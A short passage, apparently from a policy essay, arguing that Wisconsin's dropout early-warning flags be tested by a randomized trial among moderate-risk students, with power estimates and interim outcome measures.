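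Finally, the school or state should check whether flagging helps. The four-group experiment described earlier would separate the effect of the label from that of the support, but a simpler trial could show whether the two together help. In each grade, Wisconsin's system rated about 3,900 students as moderate risk. The state could have randomly chosen half of them for schools to contact first. About 83 per cent of moderate-risk students graduated on time, so a trial with a single year's group would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in the graduation rate. The state would have had to wait about five years for graduation results, but it could have compared attendance and marks within a year.
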